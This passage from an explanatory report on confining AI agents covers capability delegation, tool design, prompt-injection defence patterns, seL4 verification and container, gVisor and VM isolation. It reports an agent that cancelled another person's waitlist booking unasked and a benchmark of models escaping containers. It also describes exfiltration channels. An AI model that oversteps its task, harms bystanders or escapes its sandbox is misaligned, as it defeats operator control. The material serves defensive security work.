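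*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

Because *d* falls at every handover, a chain that starts with *d* = 3 ends after at most three handovers. No token in the chain can last longer or allow more calls than the original. But these conditions limit each token separately. An agent with one call left could create ten sub-agents with one call each without violating any condition, so the gateway also has to count the sub-agents' calls against the parent's limit. The conditions also keep the action and resource the same, so an agent that may edit a whole calendar can't use them alone to limit a sub-agent to a single event. That would require something more, such as the optional "behavioral bound" that *AGENTCAP* attaches to delegated tokens.

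A signed token is a string of text, so a model can copy it into an email. Miller and colleagues accept that confinement can fail if a program can send its capabilities anywhere it can send data. The *AGENTCAP* gateway reduces this danger by checking that the agent presenting a token is the one named in it. A developer can also keep the token out of the prompt.

### Rescheduling one appointment

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a half-hour meeting with an accountant to another time in the next five working days, but an attacker fully controls the model. What the attacker can do depends on how the developer gave the agent access to the calendar.

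The developer might give the agent a shell on the user's computer, where the user's credentials are stored, or a calendar tool that can read, create, change and delete any event. The narrowest option lets the agent change the start time of this one meeting, once, within the next ten minutes, to a free slot between nine and five. The meeting's length, title, guests and description stay fixed. A separate read-only call returns the free slots but no other information about the user's events.

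| What the agent holds | What a fully compromised model could do |
|---|---|
| Shell with stored credentials | Read, change or delete any file the user can; use every account whose credentials it finds; send data to any address it can reach; install software that keeps running after the task |
| Calendar tool with full access | Read every event, including private notes and guest lists; change or delete any of them; send invitations to strangers with private details in the text |
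| Right to move one event once | Move the meeting to an inconvenient free slot, or leave it where it is; learn when the user is free |

With the narrow right, the model can choose from at most 16 start times on each of five days, or it can do nothing. That makes at most 81 outcomes, so the model can convey at most log₂ 81, or about 6.3, bits to the accountant through its choice. The timing of the call could carry a little more. Schroeder de Witt objected to capacity limits because even one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. This model has seen little worth leaking, but those few bits would matter more if the same agent had also read the user's medical correspondence.

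The narrow right helps only if it replaces the broader ones. If the agent also has a shell with the user's calendar password, it can bypass the limits on the event. Restricting the shell to a few commands may not be enough either. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a file assistant that can only search for files and move them. An injected instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Asking the user to confirm each command would not reliably prevent this, since many users could not tell a harmful command from a harmless one.

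### Designing the tools

The calendar example depends on the tool accepting only certain arguments. The start time is a date and time within a fixed range. The surrounding software fills in the event's identifier, so the model cannot substitute another. No argument takes free text, because free text can carry stolen data out or pass instructions to whoever reads it next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could read untrusted documentation through a strict format that limits function names to 30 characters. Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, doubts that even this is safe, because an attacker might fit a harmful suggestion into a name.

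Separate read-only tools let an agent look up data without being able to change it. They can also leave out fields that the task doesn't need. For a booking assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend hiding the descriptions of calendar events, because anyone who sends an invitation can put instructions there. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that an update may give a read-only tool the power to write, so somebody has to review the changes before the agent can use them.

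OpenAI also recommends tokens that last only as long as the task. The user's request creates a task token, which the surrounding software exchanges for short-lived credentials, each for a specific resource and action. If something goes wrong, operators have to both stop the agent and revoke its credentials, because a token already issued to another service may keep working after the agent stops, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

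Credentials should also stay where the model can't copy them. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, recommends a proxy that adds the credential to a request after it has left the agent, so that the agent can use the account without seeing the password or token. This prevents theft of the credential but not misuse of the account. A proxy that added the user's credential to any request it received would itself be a confused deputy, so the proxy has to check what each request would do.

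An agent that starts sub-agents should give them less authority than it has. CoSAI points out that a sub-agent can run in a perfect sandbox and still inherit all of its parent's authority. *DelegateGuard* (2026) identifies the root cause of many attacks on agents as delegation that gives a sub-task more authority than it needs, for too long. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, allows an operation only if the configured permissions, the requesting process's capabilities, and any ceiling set for the task all permit it, so if one of these is too generous, the others still apply.

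All of this assumes that the tools do what their descriptions say. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested ways of vetting 16 tools, half of which had been altered to do harm but kept their original descriptions. The best set of rules judged 88 percent of the tools correctly. A tool is therefore part of the trusted computing base for any limit it enforces, and it should have no more authority than its job needs.

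### The gym booking

In August 2026 an Australian user named Andrew asked OpenClaw, an agent running Anthropic's Claude, to book a place in a popular morning gym class. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent found a flaw that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waitlist, which Andrew had not asked it to do.

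CoSAI explains that the agent used access it legitimately had, so it did not escape from anything. Its permissions specified which endpoint, or function of the booking service, it could call, but not whose booking it could change. The service didn't check that either. A reference monitor could have inspected every request and still allowed the cancellation, because the agent was permitted to call the cancellation endpoint. Complete mediation ensures that every request is checked, but preventing this cancellation also required checking whose booking it was.

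CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a person, an action, a resource and a condition. For the gym, the rule might let Andrew's agent cancel only Andrew's bookings. The agent could still make Andrew's bookings too early, so the rule would also need a condition on dates. The gym was best placed to enforce this because it knew who owned each booking and because any customer's software could have exploited the same flaw. Andrew could have put the agent behind a proxy that accepted only Andrew's booking numbers. If a service can't express a narrower limit, CoSAI advises refusing the delegation, which here would have meant leaving cancellations to Andrew.

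### Rules for combining tools

Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent find the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but it also severely limits what the agent can do. A useful mail assistant, for example, needs all three, because it reads strangers' messages, searches old ones and sends replies.

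Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Willison's trifecta is about stolen data, so it does not include changing state. An agent that reads web pages and can delete company records breaks Meta's rule even if it cannot send anything out. An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

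Meta gives a mail assistant as an example. Its developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, but it would then miss mail from new customers. Without access to private data, it would be safe but of little use. The developer could also let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft, though checking takes up time the assistant was supposed to save. An agent can sometimes switch from one combination of capabilities to another during a session. For example, it might first do research on the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

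The rule counts properties with little regard for how much damage each one allows. The agent that moves one meeting would have all three if it read the accountant's invitation, even though it could do almost no harm. An agent that read only trusted text could delete a company's whole database without breaking the rule. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. The rule probably would not have prevented the gym incident, since nobody had planted an instruction.

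Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They propose six agent designs to ensure this, each of which makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. Instructions hidden in the results can't affect it, but it also can't respond to anything they contain. A plan-then-execute agent sees results, but it has to choose its sequence of tool calls before it reads any of them. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, a malicious calendar entry can change the text of the email but not the recipient. The agent also can't revise its plan if the calendar contains something unexpected. In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes its plan as a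 program. Google DeepMind's CaMeL develops this approach further.

Other patterns keep untrusted text away from the model that can use tools. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. A malicious document may be misclassified, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other documents. This works only for tasks that divide into such questions. In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a model without tools reads the text and stores its answer under a label. A second model has tools but sees only the label, so it can pass the answer on without reading it. The answer may still contain text that is harmful to whoever receives it.

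The context-minimization pattern deals with malicious text in the user's own prompt. The software turns the prompt into a database query, for example, and then deletes the prompt before the model writes a reply. The model's reply can't draw on any part of the prompt that the query left out.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought general-purpose agents built on the models of the time were unlikely to provide reliable guarantees. They recommended building agents for particular applications and combining several patterns. In a commentary on their paper, Willison proposes assuming that anyone who gets text into a prompt controls everything the model does next, including its tool calls. The calendar table is based on this assumption, which makes the damage easy to assess because nobody has to estimate how well the model resists the injected text.

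### Permitted actions can still be wrong

A narrow permission limits what an agent can do, but the agent may still use it badly. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, finds that a subscription for signing documents is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor is approved and the price is within the limit, but renewing commits the company to a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A rule could require approval for every new contract, but only if somebody had thought of the case and the payment system could recognize a new contract.

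Narrowing an agent's rights can stop it from sending data to places it has no permission to reach. But *DelegateGuard* proves that if an agent is allowed to write to a destination an outsider can observe, a monitor that ignores both the content and the amount of data can't prevent a leak there. For example, a mail assistant that is allowed to write to a supplier can still reveal a rival's prices. *DelegateGuard* therefore recommends combining capabilities with checks on content and rules about which data an agent may release.

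The permissions an agent should have can also depend on what it has already done. Ravindran and Deochake note that network access makes sense for checking the weather but is dangerous after the agent has read sensitive files. They tested their rules on 20 scenarios, some of which combined actions that were acceptable separately. The full set of rules classified all 20 correctly, and performance fell substantially without the rules about combinations. The test was small, and the rules needed a description of what each task should involve.

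Such a description is hard to write for an open-ended task. Suppose the accountant has no free time in the next five working days but offers a video call the following week. Accepting would be sensible, but the agent has no right to choose that date or change the location. The description is even harder to write when the task is to find out why a program keeps crashing, because the cause could be in any file, and the agent can't know which files it needs until it has looked. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro point out that least authority must still be enough to do the job, which means granting the right amount at the right time as the work goes on.

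An agent could therefore start with very little access and ask for more when it needs it. Someone or something then has to decide whether each request is reasonable. A fixed rule can do this only for needs the developer foresaw. Users will tire of approving dozens of file requests, and an attacker may be able to mislead a model that reviews them. The developer can still set a limit on access that no approval can raise, which determines the worst possible outcome. For a broad task, that limit may have to be high enough to permit serious damage.

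## What does the seL4 proof establish, and what does it assume?

A limit on an agent's permissions holds only if the software that enforces it works. The kernel, the part of the operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, does much of this enforcement. An attacker who takes it over can ignore any limits enforced by the kernel or by software running on it. seL4 is a small kernel whose developers wrote computer-checked proofs that its code follows a precise specification and that the specification isolates programs from one another. Most published accounts of seL4 come from people who built it or work with it, but its code and proofs have been open source since 2014, so anyone can rerun the checks.

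### How seL4 controls access

Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026) points out in *seL4* that, at the usual rate of one to three bugs per thousand lines, they contain thousands of faults even if code quality has improved. Heiser's group at UNSW Sydney created seL4.

A microkernel keeps only the functions that need full control of the hardware. File systems, network software and device drivers run as ordinary processes, so an attacker who takes over one of them does not automatically control the rest. seL4 has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. At the usual bug rate, even a kernel this small would have ten or more bugs, and Heiser notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in commercial microkernels.

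seL4 has no notion of a file or a website. It manages memory, threads, messages between processes, processor time and signals from hardware, and a program can use any of these only through a capability. When the machine starts, the kernel sets aside a fixed amount of memory for itself and gives the first process capabilities to all the rest. That process can divide the memory among others, and can later take it back by invalidating the capabilities it handed out.

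Free memory can't be used until a process converts it into a particular kind of object. To create a thread, a process converts some of its memory into the record that the kernel keeps for each thread. To give a program memory for data, a process converts memory into frames and enters them in the program's page table, which determines the addresses the program can reach. Two programs share memory only if a process has entered the same frame in both their page tables, and they can exchange messages only if both have been given capabilities to the same channel.

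Every object uses memory that some process supplied, so the kernel never has to allocate more memory for itself. A hostile program that uses up its own share therefore can't exhaust the kernel's.

### From specification to machine code

The central proof is called functional correctness. The specification, written in the language of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, defines what the kernel may do in response to each request. The proof establishes that

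*behaviours of the C code* ⊆ *behaviours that the specification allows*

Suppose a program holds a read-only capability to a frame and tries to get write access to it. The specification doesn't allow this, so no sequence of requests can make the C code grant it. The proof also rules out crashes, buffer overflows and other common programming errors in the code it covers. The developers completed the proof on 29 July 2009.

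A kernel could follow its specification and still be insecure if the specification allowed one program to read another's memory. The developers therefore proved that the specification has three further properties, defined in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*. Integrity means a program can't modify data without authorization. Availability means it can't interfere with other programs' access to resources. Confidentiality means it can't learn other programs' information without authorization. Together with the proof of functional correctness, these proofs show that the properties also hold for the C code.

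All three properties depend on the system's configuration. If a developer gives one program write access to another's memory, the kernel will allow those writes. Confidentiality holds only between domains, which are groups of threads that the kernel runs in separate time slots. For some configurations, the Foundation provides a language for describing which programs should hold which capabilities, and a verified program that sets up the system to match.

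The processor runs machine code, which a compiler produces from the kernel's C code. Compilers contain bugs, and may interpret ambiguous parts of C differently from the proof. The seL4 developers therefore use a separate set of tools to prove that the compiled kernel behaves the same way as the C code, rather than trying to prove a compiler correct. This is called translation validation, and where it succeeds, the proof does not rely on the compiler being correct.

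The proof doesn't yet cover every version of seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* shows binary correctness only for a 32-bit Arm board, although *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced the same result for 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design. On 64-bit Arm, users still have to trust the compiler.

### Size, cost and track record

The first proof of functional correctness covered about 8,500 lines of C. Heiser reports that it took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools, and 200,000 lines of proof script, about 24 for each line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser argues that the effort was no greater than for high-assurance software built by traditional methods, which offer no guarantee, but accepts that it makes sense only for software that many systems can reuse.

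Verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size. Mainstream kernels have about a thousand times as much code as seL4. If their specifications were larger by the same factor, verifying one in the same way would take about a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years. Splitting a system into *k* equal modules could in theory reduce the total effort to 1/*k*, but a good microkernel is hard to split because its functions depend on each other.

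The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, developers found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, and small ones in every kind of code that the proofs assume is correct. Since the same community wrote all of this code, this is good evidence that the proof is the reason the verified code has fared better, though the unverified parts also include some of the hardest code to get right.

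### What lies outside the proofs

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems apply. The proofs also don't yet cover some versions of the kernel.

| Outside the proofs, wholly or partly | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hand-written assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm; manual review only |
| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines; manual review only, although the developers proved an earlier version |
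| Hardware | Assumed to work as its formal model predicts |
| Devices that access memory directly | Assumed to be absent or to behave correctly |
| Several processor cores | Proof in progress for a design with a separate kernel on each core |
| Real-time variant | Functional correctness proved on 64-bit RISC-V; 64-bit Arm in progress |
| Timing channels | Proof in progress |

Some of these assumptions have turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw in the code that manages the processor's cache, which could crash the whole system even in verified 32-bit Arm versions. The proofs had assumed this code was correct, so they did not rule out the crash. Standard frameworks for building on seL4 don't give components the capabilities needed to trigger it. Another flaw affected an unverified version for x86-64, the type of processor in most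 PCs, and let a malicious virtual machine and its supporting software run code inside the kernel. The release fixed both flaws.

Devices are a less obvious weak point. A network card or disk controller can often write to memory without going through the processor, which bypasses the kernel's checks. Many machines have an IOMMU, a component that limits which memory a device can reach, but none of the verified configurations takes it into account. A driver that controls such a device therefore needs its own proof or has to be trusted. The kernel's behaviour may also stop matching the proof if an attacker causes physical faults, as in Rowhammer, where repeatedly accessing memory cells changes the values of their neighbours.

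In March 2026, the 64-bit Arm version of seL4 had no proof of confidentiality. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification work, completed one later that year, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. The proof covers the virtual processors that seL4 uses to run another operating system as a guest. These were hard to verify because a guest's data can stay in the processor's registers when the kernel switches to something else.

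Proofcraft also proved functional correctness for the real-time variant on RISC-V. This variant can limit how much processor time each program uses, for example by allowing a network driver two microseconds in every ten. The seL4 Foundation says work on the proofs revealed several of the issues fixed in version 16.0.0.

### Leaks through timing

The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, which were among Lampson's examples of covert channels. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, explains how information can leak this way between two programs that share no memory. The processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast cache. When one program fills part of the cache, it may push out a second program's data, which the second program then takes longer to access. By timing its accesses, the second program can learn which parts of memory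 the first one used.

Time protection aims to prevent this. The kernel divides the larger caches so that programs in different domains use separate parts. The smaller caches inside the processor core can't be divided, so the kernel clears them whenever it switches domains. The time this takes may depend on earlier activity, so the kernel then waits until a fixed time before starting the next program. Lampson's way of hiding a program's load on the machine used the same principle.

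The kernel can do all this only if the hardware allows it. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison reports that tests on x86 and Arm processors found internal state that software could not clear, so some timing channels could not be closed. Researchers at UNSW and ETH Zürich have since built the missing functions into an experimental RISC-V platform, including an instruction that clears the core's state and waits until a set time.

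To prove that time protection works, Sison's team first has to prove it for the specification, including that the kernel accesses only memory belonging to the current domain, and then extend the proof to the C code. In a talk listed in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Sison described a new approach that breaks fewer of the existing proofs. The proof was still unfinished, and users of ordinary Arm and x86 machines would need new hardware to benefit from it.

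### A Linux agent with one way out

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to work in ordinary Linux, where its tools already run, so it puts Linux in a virtual machine on seL4. The agent has no network card or shared folders, and its only channel leads to a package proxy, a program that downloads software libraries for it. The same computer runs a service that stores the company's signing keys.

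The company should choose 64-bit Arm, because it is the only configuration listed by the seL4 Foundation that has both virtual machine support and security proofs. It would use one processor core and put the agent and the key service in separate domains. Each guest also needs a virtual machine monitor, a program that imitates the hardware Linux expects. The company should assume that an attacker who controls the guest may also take over the monitor, and should give the monitor only the capabilities the guest needs.

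Suppose an attacker controls the model completely and uses a flaw in Linux to take over the guest's kernel. If the agent and the key service shared that kernel, the attacker would have the keys. Under seL4, the guest's Linux kernel is an ordinary program without special rights. If the assumptions hold and the capabilities match the design, the guest can't read the keys, change the key service's memory or take over memory set aside for other programs, whatever it runs. It also can't send anything through the network card unless another program does so on its behalf. Hempel and colleagues had to assume that their agent could not escape from its virtual machine, and the seL4 proof comes close to establishing this.

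The remaining assumptions still matter in this design. One of the flaws fixed in July 2026 affected verified 64-bit Arm versions and could let one guest overwrite another guest's register value. The guest might also learn something about the key service from timing.

The package proxy is different because the company has authorized it to receive messages from the guest and to use the network. The theorem covers delivery of the guest's request to the proxy, but not what the proxy does next. If the proxy fetches any address it receives, the agent has open internet access in practice, even though seL4 has worked as proved. A proxy that uses its network access for anyone who asks is a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler. Heiser writes that seL4 is not prone to confused deputy attacks because it has no ambient authority, which is true of the kernel's own decisions but not of such a proxy's.

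A stricter proxy could accept only package names from an approved list, but the choice of name would still carry information. With a million packages on the list, each request can carry log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, so 13 requests would be enough to pass a 256-bit key to somebody who could see the requests. The signing keys are safe because the guest never had them, but the agent could still leak the source code it is working on. A shorter list and a limit on requests would reduce the leak without eliminating it.

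The kernel does limit the damage if the proxy fails. An attacker who takes over the proxy gains its network access but can't reach the key service's memory, because the proxy never had a capability for that memory. This matters because a proxy is a likely point of failure, as Anthropic found with the one it built.

The company could also try to prove the proxy correct. LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group is building on seL4, consists mostly of components with fewer than 500 lines of code each. Heiser reports that automated tools look capable of verifying components of that size. A package proxy would probably be larger, since it has to handle web traffic.

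The kernel proofs also don't establish everything that a proof about the proxy would need. The proxy makes a kernel call to wait for a message. Its developer would expect, based on the manual, that the call returns once a message arrives and leaves the rest of the proxy's visible state unchanged. Sison explains that nobody had proved this about the specification. The proof is hard because other programs may make any number of kernel calls before the message arrives. Sison's team had almost finished the proofs for a few such cases.

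### Where people use seL4

The largest civilian use of seL4 is in cars. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used it since 2024, starting with the ONVO L60. MEP, which supplies voice systems for air traffic control, uses seL4 to keep processes separate. Heiser says seL4 also runs in national security systems, and engineers have used it to protect autonomous aircraft for years. An earlier item in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* describes how a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, added seL4 to existing autonomous military vehicles.

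In August 2021, DARPA took a drone from that programme to the hacker conference DEF CON and invited people to attack it. Nobody compromised the seL4-based system, and the seL4 Foundation credited the kernel's verified security enforcement. The result is encouraging, but the participants had only a short time, and Anderson's warning about tiger teams applies.

Cars and drones also suit seL4 unusually well because their designers know in advance which programs will run and which of them need to communicate. A server for AI agents, by contrast, may have to create thousands of environments a day, give each one different access, and delete it when the task ends.

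Developers also have to supply almost everything an ordinary operating system provides. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" and says that most successful projects involved its creators or hired several UNSW graduates. LionsOS makes development easier, but developers have to choose all the components and connections before the system starts.

At the 2026 summit, Guangtao Zhu of UNSW presented Carrels, a prototype that adds some of the missing flexibility. It runs small server applications in containers that it can create, destroy and move while the system runs. According to the seL4 Foundation, early performance results showed low overhead. This flexibility makes verification harder because the software that creates containers and grants capabilities at run time becomes part of the trusted computing base. In a fixed system, somebody can check the capabilities once, before anything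 starts.

Another problem is that servers have many cores, while the proofs cover only one. seL4 has an unverified multicore version that uses a lock to let only one core run kernel code at a time, and Zhu found that this locking can make critical operations take around 50 percent longer. The developers are trying to verify a different design, which avoids the lock by running a separate kernel on each core. On Arm servers, the memory layout becomes known only when the machine starts, but seL4 expects it at compile time. For x86-64, the seL4 Foundation lists functional correctness but no security proofs and no verified support for virtual machines. Neutrality, which is building a cloud platform called Atoll on seL4, says it is extending the proofs to cover isolation between its customers' workloads.

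### Confining agents with seL4

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a prototype that runs each agent and each tool in its own isolated compartment on seL4. Every tool call and every handoff between agents requires a capability. The developer sets these capabilities in advance and can therefore work out what a whole team of agents can reach before running it. On AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that Hempel and colleagues also used, the prototype reduced the attack success rate from 48 to 7 percent while agents still completed their tasks.

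The benchmark shows the value of narrow permissions more than the value of a verified kernel. AgentDojo's attacks don't try to break the operating system, so the same permissions enforced by Linux would probably have given a similar result. seL4 would make a difference against an agent that attacked the kernel. The remaining 7 percent presumably came from attacks that used tools the agents were allowed to call, and even a perfect kernel would permit those calls.

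There appears to be no public report of a production system that confines AI agents on seL4. A company that wanted one today would have to run it on a single core or give up the proofs, and would also have to write much of the surrounding software itself. For a server that already runs agents on Linux, these are large drawbacks when the only gain is protection against kernel flaws.

### Can AI make verification cheaper?

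If AI could write the proofs, it would be practical for developers to verify proxies and drivers as well as the kernel. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) describes general language models failing to prove a theorem from the seL4 project, even after several rounds of receiving Isabelle's error messages. The paper proposes using a model trained for the task to suggest each proof step, with fixed rules to repair its mistakes. One theorem is a small sample, and results from early 2026 are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

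Engineers have been more optimistic. At the summit in September, Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, argued that AI is rapidly making formal methods easier to adopt. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University described agents that write system models, code and formal contracts for seL4 components and then run the verification tools. Both described working systems, but the seL4 Foundation's summaries of their talks include no figures for time or money saved. The evidence that AI can help people begin a verified project is stronger than the evidence that it has made kernel proofs faster or cheaper.

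AI may already be making it riskier to leave code unverified. Alistair Woodman, a software community leader, told the same summit that AI code analysis had gone from producing worthless reports in early 2025 to finding critical vulnerabilities in early 2026. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting some of the issues fixed in seL4 17.0.0, a release that focused on code outside the proofs. The Foundation did not say whether a model had found them.

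An AI that writes proofs does not have to be trustworthy, because Isabelle checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it. If a model makes a mistake, Isabelle rejects the proof rather than accepting a false theorem. But Isabelle can't check whether the theorem is the right one to prove. Even if a model proved that the package proxy follows its specification, somebody would still have to decide which requests the proxy should refuse.

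## How strong are gVisor, containers and virtual machines?

Most agents run on ordinary operating systems such as Linux, whose kernels nobody has proved correct. Engineers therefore add a boundary around the agent, such as a container, a process sandbox, the software gVisor or a virtual machine. Each reduces the amount of unverified code the agent can attack and has been used for years, but none has a proof like seL4's. Shayon (2026), in *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, points out that engineers call very different designs "isolated" although they fail in different ways. These differences matter more now because AI models broke out of containers and a standard virtual machine in tests in 2026.

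### One system call, four designs

When a program needs something outside its own memory, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Suppose the mail assistant has written a script that opens and reads a file of invoices.

In an ordinary container, such as one started with Docker, the host's own kernel handles the call. Kernel features called namespaces give the container a private view of files, processes and networks, so the script can name only files that the developer put there. A filter called seccomp can block some kinds of call. After these checks, the kernel opens the file with the same code it runs for every other program on the machine. gVisor's developers, in an introduction for security researchers, describe such a program as one system call away from compromising the host. A strict filter can block much of the kernel for a program with fixed needs, but nobody knows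 in advance what an agent will run, and a general-purpose filter has to leave most of the kernel open.

A process sandbox restricts a program directly, without building a separate system image for it. Landlock and bubblewrap do this on Linux, and Seatbelt does it on the Mac. When the program tries to open a file, the host's kernel still handles the call, but under Landlock, for example, it first checks whether the file is in a permitted folder. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox of this kind for AI agents. The kernel enforces the fixed rules, and a supervisor program makes case-by-case decisions, such as whether to allow a connection to a particular address. If the supervisor only approved the call, another part of the sandboxed program could change the address before the kernel acted on it. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the address, checks the copy and makes the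 connection itself.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the script and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and reimplements Linux's system calls in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. When the script opens the file, the Sentry intercepts the call and asks a companion process, the Gofer, for access. The Gofer opens the file and passes back a handle, and the Sentry uses the handle to read the data with a system call of its own. Some calls never reach the host at all. If the script asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table. The host's kernel limits the Sentry to a short list of calls, which excludes opening files and creating network sockets unless the operator turns on options that need them.

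A virtual machine runs a guest system with its own kernel, which handles the script's call. If the data is not already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel requests it from a virtual disk. The processor then switches from the guest to the hypervisor, which on Linux is usually KVM, a part of the host's kernel. The virtual machine monitor imitates the disk by reading from a file on the host. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel still needs a flaw in KVM, in the monitor or in something the guest and host share to reach the host. Firecracker, a monitor for small virtual machines called microVMs, was designed to expose as little code as possible to attackers.

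| Design | Kernel that handles the script's call | What must be free of exploitable flaws | Typical start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Host's | All the host kernel code that the filter leaves open; the container runtime | 300 ms |
| Process sandbox | Host's | The same kernel code; any supervisor | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) |
| gVisor | Sentry | Either the Sentry or the host calls it may make; the Gofer | 200 ms |
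| Firecracker microVM | Guest's | KVM; the monitor; the host calls it makes | 100 ms |

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng's comparison. All four designs also depend on the processor and on a correct configuration.

### What gVisor's developers claim

gVisor's *Security Model* sets the limited goal of giving untrusted programs fewer ways to exploit flaws in the host's kernel. Its main argument is that an attacker needs two exploits to escape, one for the Sentry and one for the host calls that the Sentry can still make. Because the Sentry and the host's kernel share no code, a flaw in one is unlikely to exist in the other. That makes the layers more independent than two classifiers that read the same text, although an attacker who is good at finding flaws in one layer will probably be good at finding them in the other. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* follows the same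 reasoning and does not count an attack that takes over only the Sentry as an escape.

gVisor's *Containing a real vulnerability* (2020) applies this argument to an actual Linux flaw. The network traffic that the exploit used would have stayed inside the sandbox, and Go's checks on memory access would probably have stopped the attack. If they hadn't, the attacker would have controlled only the Sentry. This is the developers' reasoning about their own product, not a record of an attack on it, but it explains why an exploit written for Linux is unlikely to work against gVisor unchanged.

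gVisor offers little protection against side channels in the processor, such as timing leaks. It relies on the host to limit how much memory and processor time a sandbox uses, and the operator has to set the network rules. It also can't make up for a careless configuration. If the operator shares a sensitive folder with the sandbox, the project treats reading that folder as intended behaviour. The documentation warns that "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture."

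A proof like seL4's would need a precise specification of how the Sentry should behave. The developers aim to match Linux, including its bugs, but Linux has no complete formal specification. Instead, they continuously test the Sentry with unusual inputs and keep code that bypasses Go's protections in separate files for review. They also leave out rarely used features because "there are no bugs in unwritten code" (gVisor, 2019). These practices make flaws rarer but don't prove that there are none.

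Pillar Security's *Your AI agent will run untrusted code* reports that the hosting company Modal runs more than 20,000 containers on gVisor. Willison notes that Anthropic uses gVisor for Claude.ai and Seatbelt for Claude Code on users' machines. Heavy use gives attackers a reason to look for flaws in gVisor, but it doesn't show how many have tried.

gVisor's developers don't rank it above or below virtual machines. They argue that the security of a virtual machine depends on how much host code it exposes, and that the code imitating its devices can be more complex than a simple system call. Attacks on virtual machines in 2026 supported them on this point.

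### How well models escape from containers

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether AI models could break out of containers. They built a benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, with 18 scenarios. Each one runs a container inside a virtual machine, so that a model that escapes the container is still confined. To succeed, the model has to read a file that is in the virtual machine but outside the container. It has a shell, usually with administrator rights inside the container, and is told to escape but not which weakness the scenario contains.

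The researchers put a known weakness into every scenario. Eight scenarios involve the container runtime or its settings, six involve the kernel, and four involve Kubernetes, which manages groups of containers. An expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5 according to how long a specialist would need, and two other experts checked the ratings. Scenarios at levels 1 and 2 should take a specialist less than half an hour. They include common configuration mistakes, such as giving the container full privileges or access to the interface that controls Docker. Harder scenarios require knowing about a particular flaw in the runtime or kernel, or carrying out an attack in several steps.

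Nine models made five attempts at each scenario. The larger ones usually escaped at levels 1 and 2. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. Across all levels, GPT-5 succeeded in 50 percent of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 49 percent, compared with 18 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.2, though newer than GPT-5, succeeded in only 27 percent. It stopped early in 92 percent of its failed attempts, so its score may partly reflect reluctance. When the researchers told Opus 4.5 which flaw was present, its success rate on hard scenarios roughly doubled.

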